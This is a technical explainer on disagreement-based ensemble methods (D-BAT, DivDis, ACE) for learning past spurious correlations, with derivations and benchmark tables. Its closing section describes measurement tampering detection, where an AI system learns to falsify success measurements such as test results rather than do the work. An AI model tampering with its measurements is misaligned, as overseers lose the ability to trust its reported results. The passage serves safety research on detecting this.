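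The mix rate has no clear meaning for a zero above a frog, because the intended rule separates cars from trucks and doesn't apply to frogs. A network that uses the lower picture must still classify the frog as a car or a truck. If frogs appear equally often below zeros and ones, its predictions will differ from the digit rule's on about half the images. Training for disagreement can therefore still favor the lower picture, but not the particular shapes that distinguish cars from trucks. Shirts and trousers share more visual features with coats and dresses than frogs do with trucks, which may be why the clothing task was harmed less.

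Unfamiliar images also let the second model disagree without learning anything useful, because it could recognize that an image comes from the unlabeled set and reverse the first model's prediction.

### Before deployment

A designer who wants to fix a classifier before deployment may have no inputs from the place where it will be used. Of the experiments with unlabeled data from elsewhere, the one on Camelyon17 comes closest to this situation, because both the unlabeled images and the labeled images for choosing a model came from a hospital other than the test hospital. In the digit and Office-Home experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the model with labeled images from the test distribution, which a designer wouldn't have before deployment.

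The Camelyon17 result suggests that data from one new hospital can help at another, but it covers only one pair of hospitals. The disagreement weight was also just one millionth, so the gain may come more from the extra images than from disagreement.

Real inputs may also contain too few conflict inputs. An unlabeled set with the same makeup as the ordinary Waterbirds training set would have a mix rate of only 0.05. To see how much this weakens the training signal, compare a second head that follows the intended rule with one that copies the spurious rule. Under mutual information, the intended rule's advantage is

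$$-m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

Under D-BAT's loss, the advantage is proportional to $m$. The table gives each as a share of its value at a mix rate of 0.5:

| Mix rate | Mutual information | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 2% |

By this measure, the DivDis loss weakens more slowly when conflict inputs are rare. Small batches can also miss these inputs entirely. At a mix rate of 0.01, 53% of random batches of 64 images contain none. Training on such a batch does not favor the intended rule, but both losses still push the heads to disagree.

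Raising the weight $\alpha$ to compensate also pushes the models harder to disagree on matching inputs. At a mix rate of 0.05, these inputs make up 95% of the unlabeled set, and D-BAT's second model begins to favor wrong answers on them once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.05. Minimizing mutual information causes the same problem at mix rates below 0.5, because two heads that agree on most inputs can become more independent if one of them makes mistakes.

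Benoit and colleagues suggest two remedies. A designer can collect unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate, or combine the two losses in proportions based on an estimate of that rate. They didn't test a combined loss.

Both remedies require some knowledge of the spurious rule. If the first model follows that rule closely, the model's error rate on a small labeled sample estimates the mix rate, with a standard error of at most five percentage points for 100 randomly chosen images. A designer who already knows the spurious feature can choose the images directly, as Lee and colleagues did for the chest X-rays. Choosing images this way makes the method more like those that need group labels, although it still doesn't require a diagnosis for each unlabeled image.

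### Can other inputs take the place of real ones?

Pagliardini and colleagues tried creating the unlabeled inputs for a two-dimensional task. They started from an existing point $x$ and searched for a small change $\delta$ that minimized the agreement loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} A\big(f_1(x+\delta),\, f_2(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the agreement loss on one input and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The search adjusts $\delta$ in several gradient steps and brings it back within the limit whenever it goes over. The second model then trains to disagree with the first at the new points. On the toy task, this gave two different and fairly simple boundaries without any outside data.

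The researchers report that the approach fails for deep networks with complex, high-dimensional inputs such as images. Tiny changes to the pixels can reverse a deep network's prediction, so the search can nearly always find a nearby image on which two networks disagree. A photograph of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass after its pixels are slightly altered, so it remains a matching input. Disagreement on it doesn't push either network to use the animal instead of the background.

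A generative model, such as a diffusion model trained on the source images, could make larger changes. To help here, it would have to produce cows on sand after seeing cows only on grass. If it reproduced the source distribution faithfully, all its images would be matching inputs and the mix rate would be zero. To be useful, it would have to depart from that distribution by combining familiar features in new ways. It could also depart by producing distorted animals or unrecognizable backgrounds, but the intended rule might not clearly determine a label for those images.

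*Scalable Ensemble Diversification* (2024) encourages disagreement on hard training examples instead of a separate unlabeled set. In ordinary Waterbirds, the 240 training images whose background does not match their label are natural candidates. But these images are labeled, and with two classes, whenever two heads disagree on one, one head must be wrong. Waterbirds-CC has no such images. An image there may be hard because the bird is small or blurred, but its background still matches its label, so selecting it cannot raise the mix rate above zero.

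## When do heads disagree only by being wrong?

Whenever two heads disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is wrong. This is true of unlabeled images too, although nobody knows which head has erred. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the heads' error rates on the unlabeled set, $d$ the share of images on which they disagree, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. Each disagreement adds one error to the total and each shared mistake adds two, so

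$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b \ge d$$

With more than two classes, both heads can be wrong in different ways, but their error rates still sum to at least $d$.

If the first model is 90% accurate on the unlabeled set, a second model that always contradicts it is right only where the first is wrong, so it is 10% accurate. If the first model instead classifies cows and camels by the background, and the mix rate is 0.5, it is wrong on the conflict inputs, which are half of the set. A second model that contradicts it only on those inputs makes no mistakes, but one that also contradicts it on the matching inputs is wrong on half of the set.

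So the second model can disagree with the first as often as the first is wrong without necessarily making a mistake. Any disagreement beyond that point forces errors, because $e_2 \ge d - e_1$:

| First model's error rate | Disagreement | Second model's lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Disagreement is *degenerate* when it comes from a head's errors rather than from another meaningful rule the head has learned. Disagreement within the limit can still be degenerate, since the second model may disagree on the wrong images. A designer usually doesn't know the limit anyway, because measuring $e_1$ requires target labels.

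### Reversed answers

D-BAT's agreement loss is lowest when the second model reverses every answer of the first. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that strong disagreement may force the second model into mistakes when the unlabeled data are close to the source data and the first model already does well on them. On Camelyon17, for example, ERM was 80.3% accurate at the new hospital, so a model that reversed all of ERM's answers would be 19.7% accurate.

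DivDis penalizes exact reversal, but it can still force errors. With balanced predictions, two heads are independent only if they differ on half of the images. If one head is 90% accurate, an independent head can be at most 60% accurate.

The source labels oppose such errors only if the network can't tell unlabeled images from source images.

### Telling the two datasets apart

According to Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling the unlabeled data from the source data is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose one camera took all the source photographs and another, which takes slightly bluer pictures, took the unlabeled ones. The second network can copy the background model on ordinary pictures and reverse its answers on bluish ones. It then fits every source label and disagrees on every unlabeled image without learning anything about animals.

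The earlier threshold for the weight $\alpha$ doesn't apply here. It depends on matching inputs looking the same in both datasets, so that the source labels and the agreement loss pull the same output in opposite directions. If the network can separate the datasets by their tint, reversal lowers the total loss at any positive weight.

Mutual information does not solve the problem either. A head could copy the background model on source pictures but label the bluish ones "cow" if they are bright and "camel" if they are dark. If half the pictures are bright and brightness is unrelated to the background, the two heads are independent. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, ACE, may also produce heads that perform well on the source data but disagree because of unrelated features.

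They see a similar risk in measurement tampering detection, where a classifier learns from easy cases with trustworthy measurements. It must then recognize harder cases in which an AI agent has falsified the measurements. Since the unlabeled cases are generally harder, heads could learn to disagree on them even where the intended and spurious rules give the same answer.

### One label for everything

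Lee and colleagues added their regularizer to stop a head from predicting "cow" for every unlabeled photograph. A head can do this and keep its source accuracy if some cue distinguishes unlabeled images from source images. It needs no such cue if the animal and background conflict in every unlabeled image, because the rule "cow if either the animal or the background indicates one" then predicts "cow" for all of them and still fits the source labels.

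The regularizer's penalty for a constant answer depends on the class frequencies. With an even prior, the penalty is 0.69. If the prior is the share of waterbirds in Waterbirds-CC, 23%, the penalty for always answering "landbird" is only 0.26. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, the penalty for always answering "healthy" is 0.01, so the regularizer does little to prevent constant answers when one class is rare.

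### Blended rules

A boundary can also combine two rules, like the diagonal that mutual information favors in the two-dimensional task at a mix rate of 1. The regularizer doesn't help there, because the diagonal predicts each class half the time.

Blending can also begin with the first model. Daniels and colleagues argue that training models one after another works badly when neither rule is clearly simpler, because ordinary training then tends to draw the boundary through the conflict inputs. If the first model gets half of those inputs right, a flexible second model that contradicts it on all of them gets the other half right. The two models disagree as much as the source labels allow, but neither classifies by the animal or by the background. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this likely explains D-BAT's low median accuracy across their six datasets.

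The next table compares possible second heads when the first head uses the background and the four kinds of cow and camel photograph are equally common. The blend is the diagonal from the two-dimensional task. All the heads fit the source labels, but the last three can fit them only by recognizing unlabeled images.

| Second head | Differs from first | Mutual information | Penalty from even prior | Accuracy on unlabeled set |
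|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the animal | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Blends both rules | 25% | 0.13 | 0 | 75% |
| Reverses the first head | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Uses brightness | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

D-BAT's loss is lowest for the reversed head. The DivDis loss is the same for the animal and brightness heads, and higher for the reversed, constant and blended heads. DivDis finds either the animal or the brightness head, depending on which the network learns more easily.

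### Can every head be wrong?

Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of heads can be diverse without containing an accurate one. For $n$ unlabeled inputs, there can be $2n-1$ heads such that every pair disagrees on at least half of the inputs and no head is more than 50% accurate. For example, with two photographs of cows on sand and two of camels on grass, there can be seven heads that each label at most two photographs correctly, even though every pair disagrees on at least two.

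| Head | First cow | Second cow | First camel | Second camel | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| 2 | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| 3 | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |
| 4 | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| 5 | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| 6 | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| 7 | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Head 3 predicts from the background, and heads 1 and 2 make constant predictions. The other four would need some feature that distinguishes between the two cows and between the two camels. The source labels rule out none of the seven, because the source data contain no cows on sand or camels on grass.

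Benoit and colleagues conclude that success requires both disagreement and a network biased toward rules that work on the target distribution. D-BAT relies on simplicity bias for the second requirement, even though that bias also causes the original problem.

### How small should the disagreement weight be?

Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons why their disagreement weights for D-BAT ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Large networks need smaller weights because they can more easily overfit the unlabeled set and use shortcuts to disagree on it. Smaller weights also work better when the unlabeled data resemble the source data, because strong disagreement then causes errors.

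| Dataset | Network | Weights tried | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 0.1 to 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 1 to 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 1 to 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | ResNet-18 | not reported | 0.2 |

Network size can't explain all of this. Pagliardini and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 as a case where a larger network needs a smaller weight, but the weight there was 20,000 times the one for Office-Home, which used nearly the same network. The purpose of the experiment may matter more. On CIFAR-10, the unlabeled images showed five classes that the models had not learned, so no answer on them could be correct. The aim was to make the models less confident on unfamiliar images, and their errors on the unlabeled set did not count against them.

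The tuning rule may also have favored small weights. For the other three datasets, the researchers chose the weight with the highest validation accuracy averaged over both models. By the error inequality, this average can't exceed $1 - d/2$, so more disagreement lowers the highest possible average. On the Waterbirds validation set, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would average 75%. The rule would choose two ordinary networks over that pair if each were 86% accurate, as ERM was on the test set.

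On Camelyon17, the best weight was the smallest one tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. A small weight probably helps because the network then learns its features mostly from the source labels. However, it doesn't remove the reward for recognizing unlabeled images, and it weakens the useful push toward a second rule.

A low disagreement loss on held-out data does not show that training has worked. When Daniels and colleagues selected D-BAT models on Waterbirds by total validation loss, the results were extremely poor. They suspect that D-BAT had overfit the disagreement loss, and they selected models by source accuracy instead.

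### Does the DivDis regularizer help?

In the full results from Lee and colleagues, the regularizer improved worst-group accuracy but changed average accuracy little. The table gives the chosen head's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Average, without | Average, with | Worst group, without | Worst group, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 87.2 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC-1 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
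| CelebA-CC-2 | 79.7 | 79.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 80.3 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 71.5 |

On Waterbirds-CC, the regularizer also reduced the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs from 4.7 to 1.9 points. But these results don't show that it prevented a collapse to one label. A head that always predicted "landbird" would have an average accuracy of about 78% on the Waterbirds test set and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Without the regularizer, the chosen heads had worst-group accuracies of at least 62%, so they had not collapsed. The discarded heads may have collapsed, but the table doesn't include them.

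The gain on Waterbirds-CC may instead occur because the regularizer favors the intended rule on that benchmark. It would not favor that rule on a dataset where both rules predict each class equally often.

### Shared layers and shared features

A DivDis head may still use a bluish tint even though it shares a network with the other heads. The mutual information loss also trains the shared layers, so they can learn to represent the tint if this helps the heads disagree.

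Sharing layers can also prevent useful diversity. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with a 2021 method by Teney and colleagues on the collages of four pictures. That method trains classifiers to respond to different, ideally perpendicular, directions of change in the input. With 16 separate networks, its best classifiers reached 72.1% on house numbers and 64.6% on clothing. With 16 heads on shared layers, the scores fell to 50.8% and 50.3%, about chance. DivDis beat the 16 separate networks on both features with only four heads on shared layers, so sharing can work with a suitable loss. The comparison doesn't test whether sharing keeps heads from recognizing unlabeled images.

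Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between the network's features for source and unlabeled images, a more direct remedy that they have not tested. This would discourage the network from representing the tint, but it could also remove features that the heads need. The source data contain no cows on sand, so the network could make the features of such a photograph resemble those of source images by discarding either the animal or the background. Pagliardini and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that make features alike across datasets. On colored digits, a network that uses only color already meets that requirement.

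Another remedy confines disagreement to the inputs where the heads already differ most.

### What source accuracy misses

A head that reverses its answers only on bluish photographs can score 100% on held-out source images, because none of them are bluish. Source accuracy reveals degenerate disagreement only if the head also makes errors on images like those in the source data. Tuning DivDis on source accuracy alone has the same weakness.

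Examining the images on which the heads disagree can help explain the disagreement. If they disagree on a cow on grass, where the animal and the background both indicate a cow, at least one head is using some other feature or has made a mistake. When the designer knows the spurious feature, they can measure this problem directly as the disagreement rate on inputs where the spurious and intended features indicate the same class.

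A designer can also train a separate classifier to tell source images from unlabeled ones. If the two sets are equally large and differ only in that the unlabeled set includes conflict inputs, the classifier's accuracy can be at most $(1+m)/2$, where $m$ is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.5, the limit is 75%. A clearly higher score means some other cue separates the datasets, but the heads may not have used it.

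Another option is to look at which parts of an image influence each head. Lee and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions most relevant to a prediction. On source images of a digit above a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even though both gave the same answer. A head that changes its behavior only on unlabeled images would look normal on source images, so the designer should examine those unlabeled images too.

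### What have the heads learned?

Controlled images provide the clearest evidence that disagreement can teach a second feature. Pagliardini and colleagues placed a zero or a one above a seven or a nine, with the two digits perfectly correlated in the source data. They measured accuracy on ordinary images and again after randomizing the simpler upper digit. D-BAT's first model did well only on the ordinary images, while its second did well on both and so must have learned to use the lower digit.

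Teney and colleagues' method did much worse on the same images. In five runs with two heads each, the heads lost accuracy on ordinary images without learning either digit well, or kept that accuracy but improved only slightly on the randomized ones. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that two networks can respond to the input in perpendicular directions and still encode the same information, so heads can satisfy a measure of diversity without learning different features.

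Benoit and colleagues tested whether the heads' labelings are ones that a network learns naturally. They used the agreement score, which measures how often two networks trained on the same labeling from different random starts agree on new images. An arbitrary labeling gives a low score because the two networks generalize from it differently. Benoit and colleagues report that, by this measure, the heads found by DivDis and D-BAT are well aligned with the network's biases. This is evidence against arbitrary answers, but not against every kind of degenerate disagreement, because two networks could easily agree on a rule that reverses its answers on bluish photographs.

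Daniels and colleagues measured more directly what the heads had learned on ordinary Waterbirds. They trained two heads and scored one against the bird labels and the other against the background labels, using test labels to decide which head was which. A perfect bird classifier would score 100% on birds and 50% on backgrounds. The results are in percent:

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
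|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| D-BAT, with background labels for one head | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 |

DivDis produced a better bird classifier than ERM, but its other head was far from a pure background classifier. With D-BAT, the head matched to the bird labels was much worse than ERM, and its score had a standard deviation of 19.4 points across runs. The table gives only one score for each head, so the other D-BAT head may have recognized birds better.

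The error inequality may explain this. The ERM model already classified 84.7% of the birds correctly, so a second model could disagree with a similar first model on only about 15% of the images without making mistakes. When Daniels and colleagues supplied background labels for one head, bird accuracy rose to 89.6%. They think this head then learned a cleaner background rule, which conflicts with the bird labels on half of the test images and so lets the other head disagree on more images without making mistakes.

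The disagreement weight may also have contributed to D-BAT's low score. Daniels and colleagues reused their Waterbirds-CC weight of 0.15, which is 1,500 times the weight Pagliardini and colleagues chose for ordinary Waterbirds.

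## Can disagreement be confined to ambiguous inputs?

DivDis and D-BAT can both reward heads for disagreeing on matching inputs, where any disagreement means that one head is wrong. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, pushes heads apart only on the inputs where they already disagree most. It uses existing disagreement as a sign of ambiguity because two heads that differ slightly are more likely to disagree on a cow on sand than on a cow on grass.

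The designer assumes a minimum mix rate, which determines how many inputs the classifiers are pushed to disagree on. Daniels and colleagues mostly tested minimums of 0.1 and 0.5, in versions called ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5.

### One update on ten images

Two heads can disagree about a cow or camel in two ways, so there are two disagreement groups. In the (cow, camel) group, the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel". In the (camel, cow) group, the answers are the other way round. Each update has four steps:

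1. For each unlabeled image, multiply the two heads' probabilities to get the probability that the image falls in each group.
2. In each group, select the $k$ images with the highest probability, where $k$ is the batch size times the group's assumed minimum rate, rounded down.
3. Treat the group's pair of labels as true for the selected images.
4. Add the cross-entropy on these labels to the ordinary source loss and take a gradient step.

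Apart from a scaling factor, the loss on the unlabeled batch is

$$\sum_{g} \sum_{x \in T_g} \big(-\ln p_1(g_1 \mid x) - \ln p_2(g_2 \mid x)\big)$$

where $T_g$ contains the images selected for group $g$, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are that group's labels for the two heads. This is a form of pseudo-labeling in which the heads receive different labels for the same image.

Suppose a batch has ten images and the assumed minimum rate is 0.2, split evenly between the groups. Each group then selects one image. Early in training, the predictions might look like this:

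| Image | Head 1, "cow" | Head 2, "cow" | (cow, camel) | (camel, cow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. Cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3. Cow on grass | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4. Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5. Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 6. Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 7. Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
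| 8. Cow on sand | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 9. Camel on grass | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.07 | **0.52** |
| 10. Camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

ACE selects image 7 for the first group and image 9 for the second. It trains head 1 to predict "cow" on image 7 and "camel" on image 9, and head 2 to predict the opposite. The loss is 0.87 on image 7 and 0.65 on image 9. The update moves head 1 further toward the animal rule and head 2 further toward the background rule.

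The other eight images contribute nothing to this step. Images 8 and 10 are also conflict inputs, but ACE doesn't need to use every conflict input. If the network learns to recognize the animal in images 7 and 9, its answers on 8 and 10 should change as well.

D-BAT's agreement loss on the same predictions would be 2.35 for image 1 and 0.62 for image 7. Its largest penalties fall on images where the heads should agree.

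An assumed rate of 0.6 would select three images for each group, but the batch contains only two cows on sand and two camels on grass. The third image in each group would therefore give at least one head a wrong label, even after the heads had learned the correct rules.

### One quota or two

Separate quotas also rule out the combined rules from the four-image example. Suppose head 1 predicts "cow" if either the animal or the background indicates a cow, and head 2 does so only if both do. Whenever they disagree, head 1 predicts "cow" and head 2 predicts "camel", so no image belongs in the (camel, cow) group. ACE still assigns images to that group to fill its quota, and penalizes the heads because their predictions don't match. Of the four rules that fit the source labels, the animal and background rules are the only pair that can fill both quotas without a penalty.

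An even split doesn't suit every dataset, though, because one kind of conflict may be much rarer than the other. Daniels and colleagues list the shares of the unlabeled set in each disagreement group when the total mix rate is 0.5:

| Dataset | More common conflict | Rarer conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 40% | 10% |
| CelebA-CC | 49% | 1% |
| MultiNLI-CC, two labels | 47% | 3% |

With an assumed rate of 0.5, an even split would require 25% from each group, more than the rarer group contains in any of the three datasets. Even the 5% that ACE 0.1 would require is too much on CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC. Daniels and colleagues therefore combined the groups on these datasets and kept them separate on three balanced ones. The choice had a large effect on accuracy, with separate groups doing better on the balanced datasets and combined groups doing better on the others.

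A combined quota no longer protects against rules that combine the two attributes, because every selected image may come from the more common conflicting group. In this version of CelebA-CC, where hair color is the label and gender is the spurious attribute, that group is non-blond women. Suppose one head uses gender and the other answers "blond" only for blond women. The heads disagree on all the non-blond women, which is enough to fill a quota of up to 49% without a penalty, but the second head is still wrong about every blond man.

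### Pushing boundaries into sparse regions

Daniels and colleagues give three arguments for this loss. One is that confident labels push a decision boundary away from places where many inputs lie. A boundary through the middle of a cluster leaves the network unsure about many inputs, so training it to be confident moves the boundary into the gap between clusters. Self-training often relies on this idea, which depends on the *cluster assumption*: inputs form clusters, each cluster belongs to one class, and few inputs lie between them.

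Unlike ACE, DivDis does not itself push the heads toward confident predictions on unlabeled images. Under ACE, two heads that gave every unlabeled image a probability of 50% would have a loss of 1.39 on each selected image, while heads that confidently predicted the group's labels would have a loss near zero.

The argument holds only if the cluster assumption does, and the toy experiment in the ACE paper builds that assumption into its data. Daniels and colleagues replaced the original two-dimensional task's evenly spread unlabeled points with tight clusters (standard deviation 0.01) in the middle of each quadrant, to make the data resemble two binary features separated by sparse regions. ACE's results on this task therefore can't show what happens when there are no gaps. With photographs, nobody knows in advance whether the gaps between clusters separate images by bird, by background, or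 by something else, such as the time of day.

Pseudo-labels can also reinforce a network's mistakes, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. If ACE selects a cow on grass because of an early fluctuation, it trains one head to label the image a camel, which makes ACE more likely to select the image again. To limit this, ACE starts the quota at zero and raises it by the same amount each epoch (one pass through the training data).

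*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) attributes the weakness of two other pseudo-labeling methods, STAR and ATDOC, to this kind of error. When the data has spurious correlations, their wrong labels can spread errors through training. The paper doesn't test ACE, which is less exposed to one version of the problem because one of its heads is meant to learn the background. A label based on the background would be wrong for a method that trains a single bird classifier.

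### Training both heads together

ACE's second claimed advantage is that both heads can train at once without instability. D-BAT's joint objective trains each model to disagree with the other on every unlabeled input, while the other's predictions are also changing. ACE fixes the labels of the selected inputs before each gradient step, so each head has an ordinary classification task during that step. The heads can share a network, and neither has to learn the simplest rule first.

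The experiments don't isolate this advantage. In their reruns, Daniels and colleagues trained D-BAT's models one after the other as separate networks, with half the batch size and half the total epochs for each model, so ACE differed from D-BAT in loss, training order, shared layers and the amount of training per model. Training ACE one head at a time would have tested the advantage more directly.

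*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* describes D-BAT as training its models in parallel, so joint training is not unique to ACE either.

### When do the correct rules have the lowest loss?

The third argument has a proof. Daniels and colleagues call a loss a *proper scoring rule* if no pair of heads can score lower on it than the correct pair, here a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier. A loss without this property can lead training away from the correct rules even if the optimizer works perfectly. They derive a condition for each method:

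| Method | The correct pair has the lowest unlabeled loss when |
|---|---|
| DivDis | the mix rate is exactly the one at which the two rules are independent |
| D-BAT | the mix rate is 1 |
| ACE | no group's assumed rate exceeds its true rate |

The proofs are short. Mutual information can't be negative, and heads can always bring it to zero, so the correct pair is optimal only if its own mutual information is zero. For two rules with two labels, that happens at a single mix rate:

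$$r^* = q_1(0)\,q_2(1) + q_1(1)\,q_2(0)$$

where $q_1(0)$ is how often the first rule gives label 0. D-BAT's loss is zero only if the heads disagree on every input, and the correct pair does that only at a mix rate of 1. Under ACE, correct and fully confident heads rank all the true members of a group above everything else. If the quota is no larger than the group, every selected image gets the right labels and the loss is zero. If it is larger, at least one selected image gets a wrong label.

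ACE has the weakest requirement, since a designer can meet it by underestimating the mix rate. But the comparison understates how well DivDis and D-BAT can do, because the propositions cover only the unlabeled loss. When the heads also have to fit the source labels, both methods can favor the intended rule over a wider range of mix rates, as they do in the two-dimensional task.

Guessing too low is also a problem, because the lower the assumed rate, the more wrong pairs of heads share the lowest loss. With an assumed rate of zero, ACE is the same as ERM, which Daniels and colleagues point out is trivially a proper scoring rule because it has no unlabeled loss on which the correct rules could do badly. In the ten-image batch, two heads could disagree correctly on images 7 and 9 but both follow the background on images 8 and 10. With an assumed rate of 0.2, their unlabeled loss could be zero,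 the same as the correct pair's.

The proof also applies the quota to the whole unlabeled set, whereas training applies it to each batch. For a batch of 64 images, with an assumed rate of 0.1 and a combined quota, ACE selects six images. If the true rate is also 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than six conflict inputs, and in those batches some of the labels will be wrong even for perfect heads. At a true rate of 0.25, this happens in fewer than one batch in 2,000. The assumed rate is therefore safe only if it is somewhat below the true rate, but if it is too low, the loss provides little information about which rules are correct.

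### Six datasets at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis and D-BAT on six completely correlated datasets, with true mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The datasets were: the two-dimensional task, images of a digit above clothing, images of a digit above a vehicle, Waterbirds-CC, the same CelebA-CC and the two-label MultiNLI-CC. They trained two heads on a shared ResNet-50 for photographs and on BERT, a language model, for text, and ran each experiment three times. Their main measure was accuracy on both the intended and the spurious labels, compared with ERM, so a method scores well by finding both rules.

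ACE did better than the earlier methods when its assumed rate was below the true rate but fairly close to it. The rate assumed by ACE 0.5 is too high when the true rate is 0.1 or 0.25, so it pushes heads apart on matching inputs. The rate assumed by ACE 0.1 is never too high overall, but at high mix rates the method uses only a small share of the conflict inputs. Raising the quota gradually helped ACE 0.5 a lot at low mix rates and ACE 0.1 only a little.

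The results for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC are given only as curves. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method in worst-group accuracy across the mix rates on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the text task. This is better than their theory predicts, because the assumed minimum was false at some of those mix rates. The gradual quota may partly explain this, since the heads train mostly with a quota below 0.5.

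For DivDis, the best mix rate on these datasets isn't always 0.5. The label frequencies change as the researchers add or remove conflict inputs, and so does the mix rate at which the two rules would be independent:

| True mix rate | Independent at, CelebA-CC | Independent at, MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

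DivDis meets its condition where the columns match, at a mix rate of 0.75 on CelebA-CC and 0.5 on MultiNLI-CC. It also comes close on CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 1, but only because about 98% of the photographs then show women who aren't blond, so neither rule varies much and there is little dependence to measure. The reruns are consistent with Benoit and colleagues' finding that both older methods are very sensitive to the unlabeled data.

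On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis unexpectedly tended to learn the intended rule better than the spurious one, even though ERM prefers the spurious rule and the source labels fit both equally well. The regularizer on label frequencies could explain this if the reruns used it, since it favors a head that identifies the birds on Waterbirds-CC.

The tuning probably favored ACE. Daniels and colleagues tuned each method's disagreement weight near a mix rate of 0.5 and reused it at the other rates. They tuned without target labels, using the total loss on held-out source and unlabeled data. That loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT the relationship depended on the mix rate. They acknowledge that the procedure is less suitable for D-BAT. Some of ACE's lead may therefore come from better tuning, although ease of tuning is also a practical advantage.

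### When the correlation is incomplete

Daniels and colleagues also ran ACE on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images break the correlation. In one setting, both heads trained on the bird labels. In the other, one head trained on birds and the other on background labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Method | Labels for the other head | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
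|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | Bird | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | Bird | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE 0.1 | Bird | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE 0.5 | Background | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 |
| DivDis | Background | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 |
| ACE 0.1 | Background | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 |

The clearest result is that ACE 0.5 reached 90.7% on backgrounds without any background labels, almost 18 points more than DivDis. The background rule gets 5% of the source labels wrong, so the head that learned it lost some source accuracy. For a user who wants to know which rules the data allow, ACE 0.5 improves on DivDis.

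The improvement on birds is much less certain. ACE 0.5 beat DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, but the DivDis score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Both methods also fell short of the original DivDis scores of 81.0% and 85.6%. The tuning procedures differ, so this doesn't prove DivDis is better, but the version of DivDis that ACE beat was weaker than the original.

ACE 0.1 scored 53.9% on the worst group, hardly better than ERM's 51.1%, and its results varied widely between runs. The true mix rate was 0.5, so its assumption of at least 0.1 was correct, and the correct rules did have the lowest unlabeled loss. But evidently too many other rules had the same loss. A cautious setting can therefore lose most of the method's benefit, and Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to this setting as a main limitation.

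### Detecting tampered measurements

The ACE paper also tests disagreement on language models, using a task that Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues designed for AI safety research (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023). A developer may train an AI system on measurements of success, such as whether its code passes tests. The system could then learn to interfere with the measurements instead of doing the work. Measurement tampering detection is the task of distinguishing real successes from cases that only look successful according to the measurements.

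Each dataset has two parts. In the *trusted set*, which contains easy cases, the measurements always match the true outcome. In the *untrusted set*, some examples are *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. A detector's score is its AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

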